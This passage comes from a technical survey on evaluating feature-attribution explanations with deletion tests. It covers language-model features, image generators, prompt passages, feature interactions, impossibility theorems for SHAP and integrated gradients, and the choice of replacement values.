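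Some explanations also have to be converted before the test can score them. A prototype network explains a prediction by pointing to similar patches in its training images and does not score each part, so testers first turn its explanation into a heatmap and get part scores from that, as *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) describes. A low result may then reflect the conversion as much as the explanation, and Hesse and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

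*ConEx* (2026) uses the same protocol for a new explainer. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), You's paper on the DECAF explainer, extends the comparison to real photographs. It ranks bird parts on just under 500 pictures per network, and the 16 squares of a 4-by-4 grid on 7,000 to 8,300 ImageNet photographs per network. The bird test fills the gap left by each deleted part using methods that were held out from the explainer. In the ImageNet test, a check found that the explainer's final effects exactly equal the standard, which is the circularity described earlier. The paper does not average the two sets of results into one ranking, which is sensible because the tests differ so much.

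### Features inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it to try to find features that people can interpret, such as one that responds to praise. They can then estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output and test the estimate by switching features off.

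Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a single-deletion test with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on one-sentence film reviews. Their autoencoder has 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe is linear and the other is a small neural network. They then used SHAP to explain the probes.

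The researchers delete a feature by setting its activation to zero and letting GPT-2 continue from the altered state. The deletion effect is the resulting change in how strongly GPT-2's output favors "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compare each result with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructs GPT-2's activity with no feature deleted, so the autoencoder's own errors don't count as deletion effects.

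In a first comparison of 20 randomly chosen features, the rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the sizes of the deletion effects was −0.05 for the linear probe and 0.19 for the neural probe. Neither is clearly different from zero, since random orderings of 20 features give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23. A comparison this small could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

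A second deletion experiment, on 100 individual reviews, is more informative. It compares SHAP scores computed for the review at hand with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 reviews. The table gives the mean rank correlation with the sizes of the deletion effects:

| Probe | Features compared | SHAP for this review | SHAP averaged over reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
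| Linear | Active ones only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural | All candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural | Active ones only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The large advantage of the review-specific scores disappears when the comparison includes only active features. Deleting an inactive feature has no effect, so an explainer can do well just by distinguishing active features from inactive ones, even if it ranks the active ones incorrectly. Anyone who runs a deletion test on internal features should report results for active features separately.

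The scores were worse at predicting the direction of effects. Among active features, the rank correlation between signed scores and signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one with SHAP scores computed for the individual review. With averaged scores, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.44. The gap is large mostly because the averaged scores did so badly, though Xie and Al-Moubayed count it as a lasting advantage for review-specific scores.

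They also steered features, which means adding to a feature's activation instead of removing it. Steering can have an effect even when a feature is inactive, so it doesn't test the same thing as deletion. Over 116 features, SHAP's correlation with the size of the steering effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural probe, while its correlation with the direction was close to zero or slightly negative. When they repeated the steering test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

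SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another on the neural probe, but all three predicted the measured effects poorly. Agreement between explainers is therefore weak evidence that any of them describes the language model correctly.

SHAP's scores for the linear probe are exact Shapley values, so the results don't show that SHAP miscalculated. The scores explain the probe's output, while the deletions measure effects on GPT-2. A probe can classify reviews using features that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose its next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because people use such scores to learn about the language model rather than the probe. Their results are a reason to doubt that use, but they don't show how well SHAP explains a model when the test deletes features from that same model.

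In a further experiment, the researchers changed the text itself. They deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment from each of 100 reviews, and added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to each of 100 neutral sentences. They checked whether high SHAP scores picked out the internal features whose activation had changed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.79 for added words but only 0.52 for deleted ones.

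GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" did move in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features, each by too little to detect. They warn that a null ablation, a deletion with no measurable effect, "should not be read as evidence that no feature carries the effect". The null results may also have a simpler cause. To test how much of the change each feature supplied, Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted features in the edited sentence, where the features that the missing word had activated may already have been off.

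### Features inside an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found much better agreement in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. They trained transcoders, networks that imitate one layer of a model using sparse features, to build graphs of how strongly each feature influences others. Each graph explains the activation of one internal feature at one step, not the whole image.

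For each graph, they deleted the 30 most influential features one at a time, by subtracting each feature's contribution from the output of its layer. After each deletion they measured how much the other 29 changed, which gives 870 pairs per graph, and compared the sizes of these changes with the influence that the graph predicted. They made the deletions in the original generator. Testing in the simplified version from which they derived the graph would have been circular, like testing occlusion against its own deletions.

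They repeated the test on two other image generators, FLUX.1 dev and SD3.5-medium:

| Generator | Features explained | Graphs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | Image features | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Text features | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Image features | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image features | 80 | 0.58 |

Mazur and colleagues compare the 0.68 with a mean of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model in a similar but not identical test. Individual graphs varied widely, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features in FLUX.1 schnell. The correlation also changed as the noise fell, rising from 0.56 to 0.66 on FLUX.1 dev but dropping from 0.68 to 0.50 on SD3.5-medium.

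In FLUX.1 schnell, Pearson's correlation was 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features, higher than the rank correlation. A few strong influences account for most of the variation, and the graphs predict those well. Among weaker influences, two pairs with the same predicted strength could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more.

These results support using the graphs to find a feature's main influences on other features. They are weaker evidence about the direction of an influence, because the test compares only sizes. The graphs also came from case studies that Mazur and colleagues selected while exploring the model, so the results might differ for an arbitrary feature.

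### Passages in a prompt

When a language model answers a question from documents in its prompt, a user may want to know which passage the answer came from. A passage's leave-one-out score is how much the answer's log-probability drops without that passage. In this setting, the score usually serves as the attribution itself, so researchers have to check it against some other standard.

*PICASO* (2025) tested leave-one-out scores for Mamba2-2.7B, a language model, on MSMARCO, a dataset of questions and candidate passages with relevance labels. The scores identified the relevant passages more precisely than a method that adds each passage alone and measures how much it helps. But the model may not have used a passage just because it was relevant and should have helped, so this result is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

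*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether attribution scores can show if a claim came from a retrieved passage or from the model's training. Across six models, leave-one-out scores separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. Removing the entire context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which estimates each passage's contribution from 64 random deletions, scored 0.51 on the one model tested, no better than chance.

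The paper's explanation is that a drop in an answer's probability after deletion doesn't show where the model got the answer. Suppose a passage dates a treaty to 1848, but the model learned 1846 in training. Removing the passage may make both dates less likely, because the model has lost the context that made any date a fitting answer. The probability of the model's answer would then fall whether the answer came from the passage or from training.

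Turning deletion effects into yes-or-no labels creates further problems. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for AttriBoT, a method that approximates leave-one-out scores. The rule sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. With $k$ passages, a passage counts as a source of the answer if its share is at least $1/k$. If no passage reaches that share, the rule attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge.

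Suppose four passages have scores of 6, 1, 1 and 0. Their shares are 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 0%, so only the first counts as a source, even though removing the second or third also makes the answer clearly less likely. If the scores are instead 0.001, 0, 0 and 0, the first passage has a 100% share and counts as a source despite having almost no effect. Because the rule considers only relative effects, at least one passage counts as a source whenever any score is positive. Adding a minimum raw score would fix the second case.

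The amount of computation has been another obstacle, since an exact calculation for a prompt of $n$ tokens, or word pieces, takes $n$ model calls. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with constant probability, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls. This number does not grow with prompt length. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption about the model, and the experiments so far cover a small retrieval task. If the assumption holds more widely, deletion tests on long documents would need far fewer model calls, although the measured effects would still not show where an answer came from.

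### Is there a pattern?

The results clearly depend on the model. The best evidence comes from studies that applied the same method to different models. Explainers ranked differently on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, and the accuracy of the DifFRACT graphs varied between image generators. The effect of the kind of unit deleted is harder to isolate, because the studies that deleted a word, a bird's beak or an internal feature also used different models and scores. A score of 0.68 in an image generator and 0.08 in GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that explanations of image generators are more faithful.

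Explanations are often better at finding a few large contributors than at ordering the rest. Serrano and Smith saw this to a limited degree with attention, as did Hesse and colleagues with bird parts and Mazur and colleagues with internal features, both more clearly. A developer looking for the main cause of an error can therefore trust the top of a list more than the order further down, although the GPT-2 results show that the top can also be wrong.

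There is much less evidence about signs. Jain and Wallace measured only how far the output moved, Mazur and colleagues compared absolute sizes, and the score that Kavak and Wachinger used appears to ignore signs. Xie and Al-Moubayed did test direction, and found it harder to predict than size in most of their comparisons. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for the lender, who needs correct signs.

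## What does single deletion miss when features overlap or interact?

The gap between an exact Shapley value and a deletion effect depends on how the features interact. We can find the size of this gap by splitting the model's output into a sum of terms.

### Splitting the output into terms

Let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus the output when all are absent. For any model, $v(S)$ is a sum with one term for each non-empty subset $T$ of the present features:

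$$v(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

The term $m(\{1\})$ is what feature 1 adds alone. The term $m(\{1,2\})$ is what features 1 and 2 add together beyond their separate terms, which equals $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. A nonzero term for two or more features is an interaction. It is positive if the features add more together than separately, and negative if they overlap.

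Deleting feature $i$ from the full input removes every term that involves $i$ and leaves the others alone:

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).$$

For the Shapley value, add the features in a random order. The term $m(T)$ enters the output when the last member of $T$ arrives, and it counts towards that feature. Each member of $T$ is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share on average:

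$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove both formulas in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. If features don't interact, only the single-feature terms remain and the two lists are identical. Otherwise, a feature's deletion effect includes the whole of each interaction involving that feature, while its Shapley value includes only a share.

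One example is a classifier for pictures of study rooms, with the output $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. When all three objects are present, the output is 5. Deleting the book lowers the output by 5, and deleting either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2, so the deletion effects add up to 9. The Shapley values for the book, desk and lamp are about 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, which add up to 5. The book ranks first by both methods, so a correlation score wouldn't reveal the difference.

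### Two basic cases

Take two features, both equal to 1, with a replacement value of 0. Compare a model that outputs the larger feature with one that multiplies them:

| Model | $m(\{1\})$ | $m(\{2\})$ | $m(\{1,2\})$ | Deletion effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

Both models output 1. With the maximum, either feature alone is enough to produce that output, so each deletion effect is 0, although the features together produce the whole output. With the product, both features are necessary, so deleting either one reduces the output to 0, and the two effects sum to twice the output.

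The Shapley values are the same for both models, so unlike the deletion effects, they don't show whether an applicant needed both features or only one.

Explainers can also divide an interaction differently. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at the same input, the deletion effects are $(1, 1)$ and the Shapley values are $(½, ½)$. Integrated gradients gives $(⅔, ⅓)$ because it divides each term in proportion to the exponents, as Deng and colleagues show.

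### When the better attribution gets the worse score

Suppose a lender has two records of an applicant's income, one from the employer and one from a tax return, and its model uses the higher figure. The third feature is years in the job:

$$f(x) = 4\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3.$$

At $(1, 1, 1)$ with replacement value 0, the output is 5, of which income contributes 4. Deleting either income record alone has no effect because the other remains. The deletion effects are therefore $(0, 0, 1)$, while the Shapley values are $(2, 2, 1)$.

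The deviations from the mean are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$ for the Shapley values and $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ for the deletion effects, so the correlation is exactly −1. An attribution of $(0, 0, 1)$, which leaves out income, has a correlation of +1. Rank correlation gives the same results. The attribution without income also has the lower (better) infidelity, 0 against 2.67 for the Shapley values.

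The correlations are this extreme partly because the two income records have equal scores and equal effects, which leaves only two distinct points to correlate. In a larger model, overlap would usually lower the correlation without reversing it, and the tester could not tell whether overlap or an error in the explainer had lowered it.

Overlap also affects trained models. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, measured how much of two redundant features' joint value each explainer assigned to the pair. Leave-one-out scores assigned about half, because the model could still use one feature when the other was removed. A Shapley-based explainer assigned nearly all of it when the features were highly correlated. On ETTh1, a dataset where one feature dominates and redundancy is rare, the explainers scored nearly the same in a deletion test.

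One would expect the share to be one half, rather than zero, if a model averages the two copies and the tester measures value by squared error. Removing one copy then shifts the prediction half as far as removing both and raises the error a quarter as much, so the increases from the two single deletions add up to half the increase from deleting both. The overlap in this case comes from squaring the error, since an average has no interactions.

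*ModelLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that recommends AI models for a task. A model's name and its description each helped a lot alone but added much less when the other was present, so leave-one-out scores obscured their overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect with AI agents instead of features. In its example, three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them leaves the total at 14, while the Shapley value gives each about 4.67.

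### Is this a fault of the test?

The deletion effects in the income example are correct. If the tax return had shown an average income and nothing else had changed, the score would have stayed at 5. The test is misleading only if someone treats these effects as a measure of how much income contributed.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with $-4\max(x_1, x_2) - x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two credit bureaus' reports of the same missed payment and $x_3$ is debt. The lender approves anyone who scores above −2 and refuses an applicant who scores −5. Paying off the debt raises the score to −4, which isn't enough. Correcting one bureau's record doesn't change the score, but correcting both raises it to −1, which is enough for approval. Debt is the only feature with a nonzero deletion effect, so a refusal notice based on deletion effects would badly mislead the applicant by naming debt as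 the main reason, even though every deletion effect is correct.

*MCIR* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information unique to a feature from the information it shares with others. In its experiment, a second feature copies the first with increasing accuracy. The copy's overall association with the prediction grows, but its unique information stays at zero. Once the copy is exact, the original has no unique information either, so choosing one to represent both requires an additional rule, outside knowledge, or a joint score for the group.

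One of Deng and colleagues' three principles for a faithful attribution is that the shares of an interaction given to its features must add up to the whole interaction. Single deletion fails this because it counts the interaction once for every feature involved. However, the principle assumes that the scores are shares of the output. A deletion effect is a prediction about one change, so deletion effects need not add up to any particular total.

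Researchers also disagree about whether duplicates should get credit at all. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that, when a prompt repeats information, an explainer should move credit from the copies to the parts that contribute something unique. This makes sense for a user who wants to shorten a prompt, but it would be a poor rule for the refused applicant, whose missed payment would disappear from the explanation because two bureaus had reported it.

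Sarpong and Commey say it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because that amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. I think this is right for Shapley values and deletion effects, since both are exact answers to different questions. It is a mistake to present a single-deletion score as a general measure of faithfulness.

### Deleting pairs and larger sets

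An obvious remedy is to delete several features at once. If the tester deletes a set $S$, the effect is the sum of all terms that involve at least one member of $S$. For a pair,

$$\Delta_{\{i,j\}} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} m(T),$$

where the last sum corrects for terms that the two single deletions both include. In the income example, deleting pairs reverses the verdict:

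| Deleted pair | Change in output | Sum of Shapley values | Sum for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both income records | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Employer's record and years in the job | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tax return and years in the job | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The Shapley values now have a correlation of +1, and the attribution without income has a correlation of −1. The Shapley values still overstate the effects of the second and third pairs, because one income record remains after each of those deletions.

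Deleting pairs also fails if there are three records of the same income. For $4\max(x_1, x_2, x_3) + x_4$, with every feature at 1, deleting two of the records has no effect, while deleting one record and $x_4$ lowers the output by 1. The Shapley values are $(\tfrac43, \tfrac43, \tfrac43, 1)$, so the predicted effect is larger for the first kind of pair, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects is again −1. The tester would have to delete three features at a time or, in general, as many as there are copies.

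This is the reason to measure sensitivity-$n$, or how well the summed scores of $n$ features correlate with the effect of deleting them together, at several values of $n$. Ancona and colleagues found that this correlation fell steadily for occlusion as $n$ grew in all their experiments. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or similar methods for capturing the combined effects of many features.

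They prove that none of the explainers they compared can match the effects exactly at every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. The formula for pairs shows why. If the scores equal the single-deletion effects and also predict the effect of deleting any pair, the last sum must be zero for every pair, because one score per feature cannot also describe the interactions.

Testing larger sets also takes more computation. A picture with 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and even 20 features have more than a million subsets. Sampling helps only if the sample includes the right sets. With 100 features, a random pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of containing both copies of a duplicated feature. A random set of 50 has about a 1 in 4 chance, but deleting half the input may leave an input the model was never trained to handle.

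Another option is to estimate the interactions directly. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier framework for interaction scores doesn't scale past about 20 features, while the SPEX algorithm reaches about 1,000. SPEX assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) warns that the terms $m(T)$ can amplify small errors. The term for ten features combines 1,024 model outputs, so if each output has an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, the term has an error of about $32\sigma$. SPEX instead uses a Fourier transform of the outputs, which keeps small errors small.

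### Grouping features

If the tester knows which features overlap, treating them as one is simpler. With the two income records as a single feature, the deletion effects are 4 for income and 1 for years in the job, which are also the Shapley values. Grouping takes little computation and is easy to explain to an applicant, but it doesn't remove interactions between groups, and someone has to choose the groups.

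In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) find groups of interacting pixels in images automatically. Their method starts from an important pixel and looks for others that share a large mixed second derivative with it, a measure of how much changing one pixel alters the effect of changing the other. It merges these pixels into sets, using an image-segmentation program to keep each set within a coherent region, and scores each set. They report that the method does better on faithfulness measures than earlier interaction methods, though it requires computing second derivatives.

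However, the method looks poorly suited to overlapping features. It defines two pixels as interacting if their mixed derivative is above a threshold. Overlap makes that derivative negative, as in a smoothed maximum, so a positive threshold would miss it. The scoring also assumes that two separate sets are worth at least as much together as the sum of their individual values. Two income records break this assumption because each is worth 4 alone, but together they are still worth 4. The method may still work well for features that the model needs in combination.

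### The least error any attribution can reach

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well one score per feature can, at best, predict the effect of deletions. It defines the deletion error for a set of features $S$ as the absolute difference between the change in output when $S$ is deleted and the sum of the scores in $S$, then adds up the errors over all subsets.

For the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$ with every feature at 1 and a replacement value of 0, deleting any non-empty set of features lowers the output from 1 to 0. A perfect attribution would need scores that sum to 1 over every non-empty set. This is impossible with two or more features, because each single score would have to be 1, and each pair would then sum to 2.

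You and colleagues prove that the least possible total error is the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and that any feasible solution of its dual gives a lower bound on that error. They solved the program for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. They conjecture that the minimum error keeps growing exponentially as the number of features increases.

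For the product, a direct calculation settles it. The features are interchangeable and the total error is convex, so some best attribution gives every feature the same score $a$. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ sets of size $k$, and the total error is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\,|1 - ka|.$$

For even $d$, this is smallest at $a = 2/d$, and for odd $d$ at $a = 2/(d+1)$. In both cases the minimum is $\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$, which grows exponentially with $d$. But the number of subsets grows slightly faster, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with 20. The total therefore makes the problem look worse than it is for a typical deletion.

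With 20 features, four attributions compare as follows:

| Attribution | Score per feature | Error on a single deletion | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 184,755 | 0.18 |
| Shapley values | 0.05 | 0.95 | 524,287 | 0.50 |
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1.00 |
| Deletion effects | 1 | 0 | 9,437,185 | 9.00 |

The deletion effects have no error on single deletions but by far the largest total error over all subsets. That total is about nine times the error of an attribution of all zeros, which contains no information about the model.

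You and colleagues also study insertion, which starts with every feature absent and adds a set of them. They prove that an all-zero attribution for the product has a total insertion error of at most 1, because the output stays at 0 until the last feature is added. For a sum of two overlapping products, they prove another lower bound by linear programming and conjecture exponential growth. Again, the average error can be tiny. With 18 features, an all-zero attribution has a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset.

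They describe these as results about correlated features, but the theorems involve no data and therefore no correlations. The theorems concern interactions in the model, which can occur even if the features are statistically independent.

They also prove that, for any polynomial, scores for groups can reach zero error on both insertion and deletion, using at most one group for each distinct set of features that appears together in a term. With a replacement value of 0, these groups are the sets $T$ with a nonzero $m(T)$, and their scores are the terms. The maximum of two features needs three groups, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, with scores 1, 1 and −1. However, there may be very many groups, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained system will find them.

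### Impossibility results for SHAP and integrated gradients

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether a score shows how the model responds when one feature changes near its current value. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

Their theorems apply to explainers that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorems also make two assumptions:

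1. The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, the class contains a model with any given combination of local behaviour and score. Suppose a model uses only income, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 1. Its output rises from 0 to 4 as income goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls to 3 at income 1. Completeness requires income to have a score of 3. Income also has a score of 3 in the model $f(x) = 3x$, but a small raise helps the applicant under this model and hurts them under the first.

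Therefore, no rule that uses the score to tell which of the two behaviours a model has can beat random guessing in the worst case. For any such rule, the lowest chance of a correct answer among models with one behaviour plus the lowest chance among models with the other is at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

Trained models may be far from the worst case, so this result doesn't show that SHAP is wrong half the time in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong with probability between 0.25 and 0.5. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients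 and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no explainer did well on images.

Sarpong and Commey summarize Bilodeau and colleagues' result as showing that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorems show instead that explainers that satisfy completeness and linearity can fail to answer a particular kind of question. You and colleagues contrast this result, which needs a rich class of models, with their own, which holds for very simple functions. Their claim that Bilodeau and colleagues give no clear suggestions for what to do instead seems unfair.

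Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model repeatedly works if there is a limit on how steeply its output can change. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to small changes in those features, with no false alarms. This takes far more queries than the eleven in a single-deletion test, but it tests for that sensitivity directly.

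The theorems don't cover deletion effects, which are not complete in general. For example, they sum to 0 for the maximum and to 2 for the product. A deletion effect compares two model outputs, so it correctly measures how the output changes when a feature takes its replacement value. But it can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a smaller change. In the income example with the peak at 0.8, the deletion effect is 3, the same as for $f(x) = 3x$, and it doesn't show that a raise would lower the applicant's score.

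## How much does the result depend on what replaces the deleted feature?

Testers replace a deleted feature because most models can't run with one missing. However, a text classifier accepts a review with one word removed, and a transformer can skip an image patch if the tester blocks attention to it. Even then, the model may receive an input unlike any in its training data.

### The question behind each replacement

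| Replacement | What the tester is asking |
|---|---|
| Zero | How would the output change if this feature were zero? |
| Average | How would it change if this feature had its average value? |
| Blur | How would it change if this area lost its detail but kept its rough colours? |
| Mask token | How would it change if a special symbol marked this word as missing? |
| Sample drawn independently of the other features | How would it change, on average, if this feature came from another case and the rest stayed the same? |
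| Sample conditioned on the other features | How would it change, on average, if this feature took values that fit the rest of the input? |
| Generated infill | How would it change if an image or language model filled the gap with something plausible? |

The meaning of zero depends on the data. On the lender's scale it stands for the average applicant, but in a photograph it usually means black, and a black patch can look like an object. Replacing a deleted feature with its average may produce an impossible value. If 60% of applicants own a home, the average of that yes-or-no feature is 0.6, which no applicant can have.

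Replacing a feature with its average can also give a different result from replacing it with samples and averaging the outputs. Let $f(x) = x^2$, and let $x$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability. At $x = 1$, replacing the feature with its average of 0 lowers the output by 1. Replacing it with samples leaves the output at 1 every time, so the deletion effect is 0.

### An input the model has never seen

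Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two copies of the same measurement, equal in every training example. Compare two models:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

$f$ and $g$ agree on all the training data, because the squared term is zero whenever the copies match. At $(1,1)$ both models output 1. If the tester sets $x_2$ to 0, $f$ still outputs 1, but $g$ outputs $1 + 10 = 11$. The deletion effect of $x_2$ is therefore 0 for $f$ and −10 for $g$. The deletion effect of $x_1$ is 1 for $f$ and −9 for $g$.

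With zero as the replacement value, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all return $(1, 0)$ for both models. The squared term doesn't affect integrated gradients, because the copies match at every point on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. In the Shapley values, the large effects cancel out. The same attribution has an infidelity of 0 on $f$ and 100 on $g$.

One reading is that the test has exposed real behaviour of $g$. If a clerk enters one of the copies wrongly, the output will jump to 11, and an explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero would not reveal this.

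The other reading is that the test measured behaviour that played no part in the prediction. The squared term was zero at $(1,1)$, and the training data did not determine its size. Replacing 10 with any other number $c$ would give a model that behaves identically on every input it was built for, but the deletion effect of $x_2$ would then be $-c$.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, take the second view. They argue that evaluating an explanation shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, partly because of a known form of cheating. A lender could build a model that discriminates on real applications but behaves harmlessly on artificial-looking ones. Replacing the applicant's race would produce an artificial-looking application, so the test could show no effect of race.

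Their alternative, AXE, uses only real inputs. It measures how well a nearest-neighbour predictor can recover the model's output from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. Rawal and colleagues report that it detects the cheating every time. But in the example above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each predict the output perfectly on real data, so AXE would score an explanation that credits $x_2$ as highly as one that credits $x_1$, although $f$ doesn't use $x_2$.

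An engineer worried about faulty inputs needs the first reading. The second is more useful to an applicant asking why the model refused this application, since the jump to 11 had nothing to do with the refusal. In a large trained network, a tester usually can't tell how much of a deletion effect comes from an unfamiliar input, though this was measured in AttributionLab, a testbed of networks with hand-set weights.

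### Independent or conditional replacement

Conditional sampling avoids the strange input. When $x_1 = 1$, $x_2$ must also be 1, so deleting $x_2$ has an effect of 0 for both models. But deleting $x_1$ also has an effect of 0, even for $f$, which uses only $x_1$.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but approximated it with independent samples because they are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. Their example is the model $f$ above, with two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1,1)$ the scores are as follows, with single-deletion effects added for comparison:

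| Score | Replacement | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Independent | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value | Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |
| Deletion effect | Independent | ½ | 0 |
| Deletion effect | Conditional | 0 | 0 |

The conditional Shapley value credits $x_2$ because learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, which is a fact about the data rather than the model. Janzing and colleagues point out that a program's inputs cause its output, however income, debt and employment affect one another in the outside world. Setting one input by hand is an intervention that leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, so the tester does not need to know those outside causal relations.

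This argument is convincing when the question is what the model does with a feature. But independent samples also create inputs such as $(1,0)$, which caused the problem with $g$. For $g$, the average deletion effect of $x_2$ would be −5. When two features always match, no replacement value can avoid this conflict, because showing that $f$ uses $x_1$ and not $x_2$ requires changing one without the other, and every such change produces an input outside the training data.

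Generated infill raises the same difficulty for images. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, imagine a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow in the background. If the tester deletes the snow, the infill model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The output hardly changes, so the test misses the only feature the classifier relies on. If the tester deletes the dog, the infill model may put snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky". Infill would work much better for a classifier that relies on the dog.

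### How far rankings move

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 11 replacements, including zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers depended heavily on the replacement. The test deleted features incrementally, so the later steps used pictures with large parts missing. The ranking could depend less on the replacement in a test that deletes only one feature.

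Its cause does carry over, as their analysis of linear models makes clear. Take the lender's model again, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$, and an applicant at $(1, 2, 1)$, who is two steps above average on years in the job. The tester either replaces a feature with zero or adds random noise between 0 and 1 to it:

| Feature | Effect with zero | Average effect with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | −1.5 |
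| Years in the job | 4 | −1 |
| Debt | −1 | 0.5 |

If the tester replaces the deleted feature with zero, years in the job has the largest effect. If the tester uses noise instead, the effect depends only on the feature's weight, and income has the largest effect. Gradient times input matches the first column, and the absolute values of the plain gradients are proportional to the second.

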